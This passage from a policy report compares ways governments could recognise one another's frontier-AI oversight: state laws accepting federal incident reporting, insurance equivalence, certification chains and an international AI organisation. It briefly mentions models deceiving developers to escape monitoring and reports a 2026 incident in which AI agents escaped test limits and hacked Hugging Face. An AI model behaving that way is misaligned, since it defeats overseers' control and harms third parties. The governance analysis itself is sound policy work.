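California's version covers only the reporting of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophe that a model helped cause, death or injury resulting from theft of model weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) allows but does not require the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. A federal document can qualify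 without requiring any report to California, provided its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this section" and it is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

A developer that wants to use the federal route must declare its intent to the Office. The state then treats the developer as complying with the reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it has broken California law. The developer can revoke its declaration, and the Office must revoke the designation if the federal document stops qualifying.

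Suppose the federal government published guidance that asked developers to report critical incidents to CAISI within ten days. California could designate it, because the state's own limit is normally 15 days. A developer that chose the federal route would report to CAISI instead of California. If it reported on the twelfth day, it would breach state law by missing the federal deadline, even though it had met California's original one. The guidance might be voluntary everywhere else, but it would bind a developer that chose to follow it in California.

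The California clause shows how a host could accept the content of a foreign standard and still punish a breach under its own law. This deserves more attention than it has received, because federal oversight of frontier AI is largely voluntary, and a host that accepts voluntary standards would otherwise seem to give up its legal power over the developer.

New York's clause is nearly the same, but under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* a developer must send the state a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. The state therefore still gets the information and gives up only its own form and deadline. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this "federal reciprocity", but in insurance terms it is unilateral recognition, because the federal government promises nothing in return.

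Illinois went much further. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, a developer that follows a designated federal rule complies "with this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* reads this as covering the safety framework that large developers must publish, the yearly independent audit and incident reporting. In exchange, Illinois sets stricter conditions for the federal rule, which must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act and require outside audits at least as strict as the state's own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out the audit condition as an addition to the California and New York model.

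| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, after consulting the Attorney General |
| Wording of the power | "may" designate | "may" designate | "shall" designate |
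| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Because the deadlines differ, the result depends heavily on which state makes the comparison. New York and Illinois would probably have to reject the imaginary ten-day guidance that California could accept. Illinois also drafted its rules for ending recognition less carefully than the other two states. Its agency must update its website if a federal rule no longer qualifies, but the Act provides only that a developer's protection lasts until the developer gives it up. A court might well decide that a rule removed from the list no longer protects anyone, but California and New York settled this point in the text of their laws.

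None of the three states appears to have designated a federal rule. Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step in September 2026. In August, California's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explained how developers should report to the state and mentioned no federal alternative. New York and Illinois have had little reason to hurry. New York's enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duty a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

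Officials also have little to designate. CAISI's agreements with developers are not laws, regulations or guidance documents, and the White House testing framework is unpublished. The Act orders Illinois's officials to designate at least one federal rule that meets all four conditions, which may be a particular problem because no federal rule seems to require the audits.

### From a federation to foreign governments

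An obvious objection is that California is part of the United States. Californians vote in federal elections, and federal and state authorities can both take a developer to American courts. A European regulator that relied on CAISI would have none of these assurances. The states may also have written their clauses partly to protect their laws from pre-emption. Congress can override state law, and courts sometimes find that a federal law has done so by implication. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses reduce this risk by easing conflicts between state and federal rules. The threat was real, since a presidential order of December 2025 had created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as CSIS recounts. The EU faces no such pressure to accept American rules.

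The objection is right about the motive for trust but weaker on the method, because a legislature can treat federal and foreign regimes the same way. For either, it can define a test of equivalence, let firms choose the outside rule, punish breaches at home and revoke recognition. American states already use a similar method in insurance, where their regulators list the foreign countries whose supervision of reinsurers they accept. The New York department that will decide on federal AI rules also supervises the state's insurers, so it has experience of judging foreign regimes.

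Still, all three AI clauses accept only federal rules. OpenAI had asked California to accept a European code, but the law the state passed does not. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and they have followed it on this point. American legislators have accepted equivalence for AI, but they have not yet extended it to a foreign government's rules.

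### A determination split by purpose

If a government did want to recognise a whole foreign regime, it could follow Solvency II and make a separate finding for each purpose, as the EU does for reinsurance, group capital and group supervision. For AI, the natural division is between pre-release testing, supervision of the developer and incident reporting. The following sketch applies that structure with the EU as host and the United States as home, though neither has proposed it.

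A finding on pre-release testing would cover named risks, such as biological weapons. The AI Office would need to know that the testers had adequate access to the model, were independent of the company, and would share enough of their results for others to judge them. The Office would keep its own tests for risks that the American authority does not examine, such as threats to fundamental rights. CAISI is the obvious candidate for such a finding, but some of its work is secret, which could rule out a finding on the risks it knows best.

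A finding on supervision, modelled on Solvency II's Article 260, would save the most effort and be the hardest to justify. Existing US state laws give the AI Office only part of what it would need from a home authority. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer largely chooses what to commit to. An authority can therefore enforce the law fully without deciding whether the developer is safe enough. Illinois's audits will add an outside check from 2028, but the auditor will mainly report on whether the developer complied with the state's requirements. For now, the EU could more easily do the reverse and ask other governments to rely on its supervision of Mistral.

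Incident reporting would be the easiest place to start, because the host needs facts more than judgement. The EU could accept reports in the Californian format for the catastrophic incidents that both sides cover, and keep its own rules for the rest. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign authorities. Under the New York solution, the developer could avoid this problem by sending the AI Office a copy directly. But a finding on incident reporting would also be the least valuable, because a company that has already written one report saves little by not having to write another.

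The host would keep an emergency power under all three findings, as Caputo and colleagues advised for the UK. Each finding would also need to expire well before the ten years that Solvency II allows for provisional equivalence. Ten years is tolerable in insurance because an insurer's main risks change slowly, but a judgement about how well an authority tests frontier models could be out of date within a year or two, even if neither government had changed its rules.

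## The case for recognising test results and certificates instead

A government can also use foreign evidence without judging the foreign regime. If an American laboratory was competent and had enough access to a model, the AI Office could accept its test report regardless of what the Office thought of American AI policy. It could also accept work from private testers, for whom there is no regime to assess.

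Companies routinely trade ordinary goods on the basis of recognised test results and certificates. This depends on a chain of checks that took decades to build, and only parts of that chain exist for AI.

### The chain behind an ordinary certificate

Suppose a Malaysian factory wants to sell an electric kettle in Australia. A technical standard defines a safe kettle and how to test one. A laboratory tests the kettle against that standard and issues a report. Malaysia's standards department, which is also the national accreditation body, has already examined the laboratory and found it competent. The Malaysian and Australian accreditation bodies belong to an international arrangement whose members inspect one another and agree to trust one another's findings. The Australian buyer can then rely on the report without knowing anything about the laboratory or Malaysian consumer law. The Asia Pacific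 Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) describes the aim as "tested/inspected/certified once, accepted everywhere".

On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ran the worldwide arrangement for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which ran the one for laboratories. Its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), includes a one-sentence clause for use in laws and contracts. An authority that adopts the clause accepts results from any body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". That condition matters because accreditors join for one subject at a time. Malaysia's accreditor joined for quality management in 1999, environmental management in 2006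 and information security in 2017, according to JSM's *Regional International Recognition*.

Other members evaluate each accreditation body against an international standard (IAF, 2026), and APAC (2025) has rules for suspending or withdrawing a signatory's status. This process is similar to the review of an insurance equivalence decision, except that the evaluators judge the accreditation body rather than the country's laws.

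### How far the chain reaches AI

The main AI standard in this system is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to handle the risks of AI. An auditor might check that a company assesses risks before a release, has put someone in charge of them and corrects the problems it finds, but does not measure what a particular model can do. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems, and that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

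Accreditation bodies have moved quickly to support ISO/IEC 42001. Since 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set extra requirements for the firms that certify AI management systems. The UK's accreditation body has completed a pilot and is taking applications, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Singapore has its own programme, described in SAC's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. India's accreditor checks certifiers' paperwork against ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) shows.

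International recognition has gone less far. APAC (2026) lists AI management systems among the subjects it covers, so the chain is formally complete for Asia-Pacific accreditors that have signed up for that subject. It is unclear whether the worldwide arrangement covers them. IAF named no AI standard among its additions for 2024, though IAF (2025) announced that members had voted that December to add the standards on anti-bribery and compliance management. The anti-bribery standard dated from 2016, eight years before the vote, and the same delay would keep ISO/IEC 42001 out until 2031.

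One certifier's experience suggests that "certified once" has not yet been achieved. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that the American accreditation body had approved it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, as the British and Dutch bodies already had. With full recognition, one of these approvals should have been enough, though BSI presented the third as an achievement and may have wanted a local mark for each market.

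The more serious gap for frontier AI is at the start of the chain, where there is no agreed standard for testing what a model can do. The Standards Council of Canada, writing in IAF (2025), calls ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" and recommends that certifiers in higher-risk settings combine it with a specialised scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as they do for food safety.

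When regulators agree on a definition before they agree on a test, laboratories can apply the definition differently, as happened with nanomaterials. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes how the European Commission defined a nanomaterial in 2011 as a material in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories used different measuring techniques, so they classified identical materials differently. A later project, NanoDefine, had to develop common methods and test them across laboratories. The same could easily happen with frontier AI. Two governments might agree that no model should give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, but their testers might still disagree about whether a given model does.

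Under EU law, if a company follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the corresponding legal requirement. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the company must still comply with the law but no longer has to justify its own method in detail. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The European standards now in preparation are mainly for high-risk systems, so they will not help developers of frontier models much either.

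### Product agreements and Article 39

For some products, accreditation is not enough, because the law requires a check by an outside body and specifies which bodies may do it. In the EU these are "notified bodies", which member states designate. Governments can add foreign bodies to the list through a mutual recognition agreement on products. Under the usual kind of agreement, a laboratory in the United States may certify American equipment against European rules, and a European laboratory may certify European equipment against American rules. Each side keeps its own rules and accepts that the other's laboratories are able to apply them.

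Even this limited form of recognition can fail. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998. The part on telecoms equipment came into use, but the parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned, largely because American regulators were reluctant to rely on European bodies.

Article 39 of the AI Act allows the same arrangement for AI. A body in a third country may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. With an agreement between the EU and Canada, for example, a Canadian firm could assess a Canadian facial recognition system under the AI Act, not Canadian law, and certify it for sale in Europe. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements.

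The article does not cover general-purpose models. It belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, while a separate chapter sets out the duties of frontier developers and gives notified bodies no role. If a company built a high-risk system on a frontier model, a foreign body might certify the system, but the AI Office would still supervise the model's developer. Even among high-risk systems, most do not need an outside check, because their providers may assess them internally. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as certain medical devices.

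No agreement under Article 39 seems to exist yet. The EU's older product agreements, with countries such as Switzerland, Japan and the United States, cover goods like machinery and telecoms equipment. Since the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, neither side has much reason to hurry.

The EU may not need an agreement for frontier models. The developer has to evaluate its model and submit the evidence to the AI Office, which decides how much weight it deserves. That evidence can already include a foreign evaluation, but the Office needs enough information to judge the work.

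### Reports that a foreign regulator could use

In a 2024 paper for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, Howell and Ifayemi compared the documents that eight policy frameworks required from developers of large models (*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*). They found few conflicts, but mainly because the frameworks contained so little detail. They expected conflicts to appear as the EU and the G7 added detail, and recommended that governments first agree on which models to cover and then on the form and content of the documents. They also warned against settling on a "lowest common denominator". Some of the frameworks they studied are now out of date, including an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

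By early 2026, the EU's Code of Practice had supplied much of the missing detail, and developers were preparing their first reports under it. In February, Christoph (2026) argued in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the AI Office should require a standard summary with each report. The summary would identify the version of the model, the access the testers had, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, their statistical tests and the dangers they looked for. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met their own thresholds. Without a common format, a developer might have to prepare a different package for each of five governments.

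A host that sees only percentages, without these details, could easily rely on the wrong result. Suppose one team puts 200 questions about dangerous pathogens to a model through its public interface, with all safeguards on, and gets useful answers to two. Another team works with the safeguards off, spends weeks refining its questions and gets useful answers to 80. Both results, 1 percent and 40 percent, may be accurate. The first measures how well the safeguards resist a casual user, while the second measures what a thief might get from stolen weights.

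Christoph wants regulators and AI institutes to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report, so that they can recognise results "without full mutual recognition". They would not have to use the same tests or agree on how much risk is acceptable. To address the shortage of qualified testers, Christoph also proposes that the Commission endorse minimum conditions for the independence and access of outside evaluators, and start to define an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Laboratories that test kettles already have both accreditation and an agreed test. The proposal would not supply an agreed test for AI models, so each regulator would still need people who could tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

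Faveri and colleagues go further and want certification to be the "unifying layer" between different AI regimes. A company would obtain two certificates based on one standard, one for its management system and one for its product. Existing accreditation networks would extend their arrangements to AI, and governments would favour certified systems when they buy. Countries could add their own priorities to a common baseline. The product certificate would correct the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, that it covers only the organisation. But it depends on product tests that do not yet exist for the most dangerous capabilities, so the plan is not yet workable for frontier AI. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and large developers would be among those to benefit most from a certificate that many countries accept, although Faveri and colleagues declare no conflict of interest.

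### What the 2026 country indicators show

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, tried to measure how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, including the United States, China, the UK, France, Germany, India and Brazil. Researchers searched public sources for evidence on 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D. One indicator covers "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, or seven of the 24, reached the top two tiers on that indicator, while 16 did for setting and updating standards and more than 40 percent did for independent verification. The study deliberately gives no overall country scores or rankings.

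The indicator combines six questions, only one of which concerns certification, so it does not show that seven countries recognise one another's AI certificates. That question is whether the national accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement, which need not cover AI, and the answer affects only the top tier. A country can reach the second tier through joint investigations, rulings against foreign AI providers and a procedure for cross-border complaints, without recognising any foreign certificate. A country that had signed an accreditation arrangement and a cooperation memorandum but done nothing else the indicator counts would fall into the lowest tier.

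The indicator therefore measures cross-border enforcement more than recognition. Its low score is still relevant, because a host that accepts a foreign certificate may need help from abroad if the certificate turns out to be false. For test results, the study recommends that governments first compare methods and run joint evaluations, as several AI institutes already do, and only then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

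### When the evidence goes out of date

Unlike a kettle, a frontier model may change within a month of passing a test. Bisconti and Galisai note that developers update models frequently and that further training changes their behaviour, so a single evaluation at launch is not enough. Suppose testers find in March that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help. In May the developer gives it new software tools and lets it work unattended for days. The March report is still accurate about the model as tested, but the regulator can no longer rely on it to judge what the model can do now.

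Certificates for management systems are similarly limited, because they show only how a company was organised when the auditors visited. A company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model. In insurance, the home supervisor keeps watching the firm after the host has recognised the regime, and can intervene if the firm's finances weaken. A certifier can suspend a certificate but cannot order a developer to do anything. The developer also normally pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

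Supporters can reply that good certification continues after the first audit. DEKRA (2025), a German certification company, includes follow-up audits and recertification in its ISO/IEC 42001 service. Bisconti and Galisai propose closer monitoring of the systems themselves. Developers would track some measures continuously, repeat other tests at intervals and decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. They would also maintain an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, and revise it whenever they retrained the model. A host could apply the same idea by accepting a report only for a named version with a named set of tools, in which case the March report in the example would lapse in May.

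This solves the problem of ageing only if somebody notices the change. The developer knows first and may have a commercial reason to decide an update is too small to count. An auditor who visits once a year would probably find out too late. Frequent full evaluations would be very expensive, as Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge.

A better reply is that a host that recognises only test results keeps supervising. Under insurance equivalence, the host hands over part of its job, so it needs a home supervisor who will keep doing it. If the AI Office merely accepts an American test report, it avoids repeating the test and keeps all its powers over the model. An outdated or mistaken report is therefore less dangerous than misplaced trust in a whole regime.

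The drawback is that the host saves less work. The AI Office's small evaluation unit would still have to follow each developer between tests. A country with no AI authority would be worse placed, since nobody there would notice when a certificate was no longer accurate. Such countries are also the most likely to accept foreign evidence. Christoph expects the EU's approach to spread most easily among countries that import AI, because those with AI industries may prefer to build up their own evaluators.

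## The case for a common international standard first

A host needs a standard for either kind of recognition. To recognise a regime, it has to compare that regime with something, and to accept a test report, it has to know what the test should have found. The European Commission could compare foreign insurance regimes with Solvency II, but most governments have no comparable law on frontier AI. One can therefore argue that recognition between pairs of countries is premature, and that governments should first agree on a minimum standard and on who will verify that countries meet it.

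A common standard would also save work. If 20 countries each judged the other 19, they would make 380 determinations, possibly against 20 different standards. One organisation applying one standard would make 20. The real saving would be smaller, because few countries are home to frontier developers. If only four of the 20 were, the countries would make 76 determinations between them. But each of the four home authorities would still have to satisfy 19 host countries, whose requirements might all differ.

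*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states for meeting international standards on AI oversight, excluding military and intelligence systems. Trager and colleagues also give the best reason to doubt recognition between pairs of countries, though they do not argue against it themselves. Even if every state set up an AI regulator, they write, it would remain unclear whether the rules were in harmony and whether states were regulating successfully.

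### Certifying states instead of companies

The IAIO would develop its standards with national regulators. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. Assessors would probably look at results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already does this when it grades countries on 11 outcomes.

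Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which a state would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. The threshold for models has dated quickly, since the EU now presumes systemic risk only at 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many. To account for this, regulators would adjust the threshold as algorithms improve.

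As in an equivalence decision, the IAIO would judge the regime and leave the companies to their home supervisor. An American agency would inspect American developers, and the IAIO would inspect the agency's work. Trager and colleagues chose this division partly because states with weaker AI industries might otherwise use international inspections to learn the leaders' trade secrets. A small state without its own experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

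Under Solvency II, the Commission judges a foreign regime against EU law, and its decision counts only in the EU. The IAIO would apply a standard that its members had agreed, and every member would act on the result. The proposal also describes a single certificate for full compliance, whereas Solvency II lets the Commission recognise a regime for some purposes and not others, or provisionally.

### Trade restrictions and the loss of a certificate

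An equivalence decision relieves foreign firms of a burden, but British reinsurers do a great deal of business in the EU without one. An IAIO certificate would decide whether foreign firms could sell in member states at all, because members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Suppose a Canadian company builds hospital software on a model trained in an uncertified country. Other members would have to refuse the software, even if Canada were certified and its regulator had done everything right.

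Members could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified states. In the strongest version of the plan, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. This is meant to solve a familiar problem with international agreements, where punishing a rule-breaker is costly and each government would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions were already law everywhere, enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to stop it. Solvency II has no such requirement. The EU does not ask Switzerland to penalise countries that the EU has not recognised.

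Trager and colleagues concede that the strong version would take more political will to start, and that if one key market left, others could follow, which would weaken or destroy it. They also acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. A customs officer inspecting a car, for example, cannot see which model helped write its code.

They are more confident about trade law. World Trade Organization rules let states restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided the restriction is not arbitrary and no milder measure is reasonably available. An agreed international standard would help a state defend its ban, because the rules on technical barriers to trade favour measures based on such standards. Equivalence raises the same legal problem to a lesser degree, since it favours some countries without shutting out the rest.

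The plan gives least detail on how a state would lose its certificate. A state must maintain its compliance, but Trager and colleagues do not specify who would withdraw the certificate, how much warning the state would get or how it could regain it. These details matter more here than in insurance, because the penalty would apply in every member's market at once. The IAIO would need a withdrawal procedure, as the EU and the parties to the Berne agreement have, and probably a warning stage like the FATF's "grey list", which names countries with weak controls without treating them as the worst cases.

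Trager and colleagues describe a compromise from aviation that may suit AI better than their main plan. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it does not impose bans. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment of whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can keep that country's airlines out if it does not. A similar arrangement for AI would let the EU or Japan make its own decisions using shared standards, so home authorities would not face a different test from every host country.

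The record of these older bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain a good part of the decline. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, which is good evidence that the threat of a bad grade leads countries to change their laws. They admit that it is much harder to tell whether this has reduced money laundering.

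### What governments signed in autumn 2026

Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the structure of such a regime within six months of a summit. Three years later there is no IAIO, but two political declarations from autumn 2026 are partial steps towards one.

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It carries 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. Finland has two signatures because its president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives the number of countries as 20. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026)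 counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either that count includes Finland twice or another country had joined overnight, since the Call was open to new signatures. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not.

The second, the Paris Declaration of 9 November, came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France, and companies signed it alongside governments. The published lists of countries backing it also differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Nine is the better figure because the declaration was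 still collecting endorsements when Canada published its list.

The Dutch list also has nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. The Canadian list adds a tenth, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and four civil-society groups. Neither government explains the difference. The "dozens" of countries mentioned in coverage such as The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) seem to have signed a separate declaration about children.

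| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access | A common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| Verification | UN members should explore an institution able to "enable verification" | An urgent priority, but nobody has the task |
| Comparable evaluations | Access to trusted evaluation for countries in every region | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public shared repository |
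| Safety standards | Governments should develop and coordinate common standards | Standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Work towards a common classification and timely sharing |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine countries and nine companies |

The Call is closer to the IAIO, although its signatories ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. That institution would also convene states when models crossed agreed capability thresholds, a task no insurance body has.

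The Paris wording on standards would suit a supporter of equivalence better. A national authority that may "recognize" a standard could presumably recognise another country's, so a British regulator could accept an American standard and still keep to the declaration. But the signatories set no minimum for what an authority may recognise, and someone who wants a common minimum first would say that this omits the most important part.

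They did not settle verification either. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text omits the word. The omission may only be a late change to the draft, but even the longer version does not provide for a verifier. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. The complaint is fair about independent evaluation, because developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice.

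Governments' and developers' promise to publish evaluations in one format may be the most useful one for recognition. If they keep it, a regulator in Ottawa could compare results from London and Paris without first judging either regime. Christoph asked the AI Office for something similar. However, the promise excludes sensitive findings, which are likely to include much of the work on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

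### What insurance supervisors agreed on first

Insurance supervisors had a common international text long before the EU made its first equivalence decisions. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards, has issued core principles since the late 1990s. There are now about two dozen, covering matters such as the supervisor's independence, licensing, company governance, capital, group supervision and the exchange of confidential information.

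The principles largely give supervisors a shared vocabulary. For instance, they require supervisors to set at least two capital levels. A supervisor has no reason to intervene over capital if an insurer is above the higher level. If the insurer falls below the lower level, the supervisor takes its strongest measures, which can include closing the insurer to new business. The principles do not fix either amount, so a Bermudian and a German supervisor may require very different sums from the same insurer, but each knows what the other means by a minimum capital requirement. The IAIS has no power to certify or punish a country, but the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess how well countries observe the principles.

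When the Commission found Switzerland and Bermuda equivalent in 2015, it compared them with Solvency II rather than with a global minimum. It could hardly have used a global capital standard, because the IAIS had announced one in 2013 but adopted it only in December 2024, after a long argument over whether an American method gave comparable results. If the EU had insisted on a common standard first, Swiss and Bermudian companies would have waited nine more years. That standard is meant only for large international groups.

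This history weakens the case for settling a full standard before any recognition begins. Negotiations on insurance capital took eleven years, which would be far too long for AI, where the 10²⁴ threshold went out of date in about three. Insurance supervisors also managed without an organisation that certified countries.

But the same history counts against starting now, without any common standard. The supervisors who judged Bermuda had shared a vocabulary for well over a decade, and the Commission had a detailed law to judge by. AI officials have no equivalent of insurance's core principles, and few outside the EU have a law. They do not yet agree on what counts as a serious incident, or on how much access a tester needs for a negative result to mean anything. Agreeing on such definitions would be a much smaller job than agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, and the insurance record suggests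 that it has to come first.

### A standard without the United States and China

The obvious objection to the IAIO is that it might certify few of the places where companies make frontier models. If the signatories of the two declarations founded it, it could certify France (home to Mistral AI), Canada (Cohere) and the UK (Google DeepMind's head office). It would need the cooperation of the US and Chinese governments to certify the countries where OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers are based.

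The import ban would then hurt the members more than its targets. Each member would have to stop its own companies and hospitals from using most of the best models, while an American developer would lose only some of its foreign customers. Members would probably exempt American models, and the standard would then miss most of the risk. Members also could not count on the other half of the plan. Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that chip factories cannot easily do without, but neither government is likely to cut off the United States over AI safety standards. The US government can also retaliate, and in June it showed it was willing to cut off foreigners' access to American models.

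Trager and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest giving the most advanced AI states more say in the organisation, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does by reserving board seats for the leaders in nuclear technology. They also suggest starting with a small group of like-minded countries and expanding later, though such a group would have less legitimacy with the states it left out.

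A better seat on the board would not be enough to bring in the United States, however. The plan assumes that the leading AI states have begun to regulate at home and will combine licensing with liability. Without a federal licensing statute, the United States would fail the certification test that Trager and colleagues sketch, even if it wanted to join.

The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although their government did not, so a common evaluation format could reach many of the most important models without that government's agreement. This would help hosts that want to accept test results. The format could not replace certification, because a company's signature does not create a home supervisor, and the IAIO would monitor companies only at the request of the state with jurisdiction over them.

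The next opportunity to agree on a common standard is the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The UK takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that after the Paris meeting, the UK still intended to bring international AI standards to the group. Even a successful summit would probably produce principles first and a verifier much later. In the meantime, people in other countries will keep getting access to American and Chinese models, and their governments will have to decide for themselves how to handle them.

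## The case for keeping the decision at home

A government can object to recognition even where a good common standard exists. It answers to its own public for harm at home, and voters are unlikely to accept a foreign agency's approval as an excuse. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of a House of Commons science committee, wrote to the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about an incident in July in which several agents from OpenAI, an American company, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Onwurah can question Narayan in Parliament but cannot make an American official appear.

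Governments that disagree about AI tend to agree that each should make its own decisions about it. Burnham, the British prime minister, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in September 2025 that Europe sets its own digital rules and will always decide for itself. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on those supplying AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and strictly obey their laws.

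### What a host cannot see

Insurance supervision has already produced one bad case of deference. AIG, a large American insurer, had a subsidiary whose traders worked in London. An EU directive required such foreign groups to have a home supervisor for the whole group, and the French banking regulator accepted the US Office of Thrift Supervision in that role, a decision the American agency announced in February 2007. In 2008 the London trades brought the parent company close to failure and left American taxpayers exposed to $182 billion, according to Riles's *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (2014). The agency's director later compared its responsibility for the subsidiary to "a gnat on an elephant", and the French regulator denied ever having authority over the subsidiary.

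The AIG case predates Solvency II and involved financial bets more than ordinary insurance, so it does not discredit the present system. But it shows how two authorities can each deny responsibility for the same company. The home country paid because it had its own reasons to rescue AIG. The US Treasury would have no such reason to pay if an American model caused a disaster in Spain.

Verdier argues in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (2011) that a host country can read another country's laws, but cannot easily observe how expert, honest or energetic its regulators are, or how hard they work when the victims are foreigners. Some regulatory failures stay hidden until the losses are catastrophic. Verdier's examples are the careless American investigations of the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the weak supervision of Iceland's banks before they collapsed in 2008.

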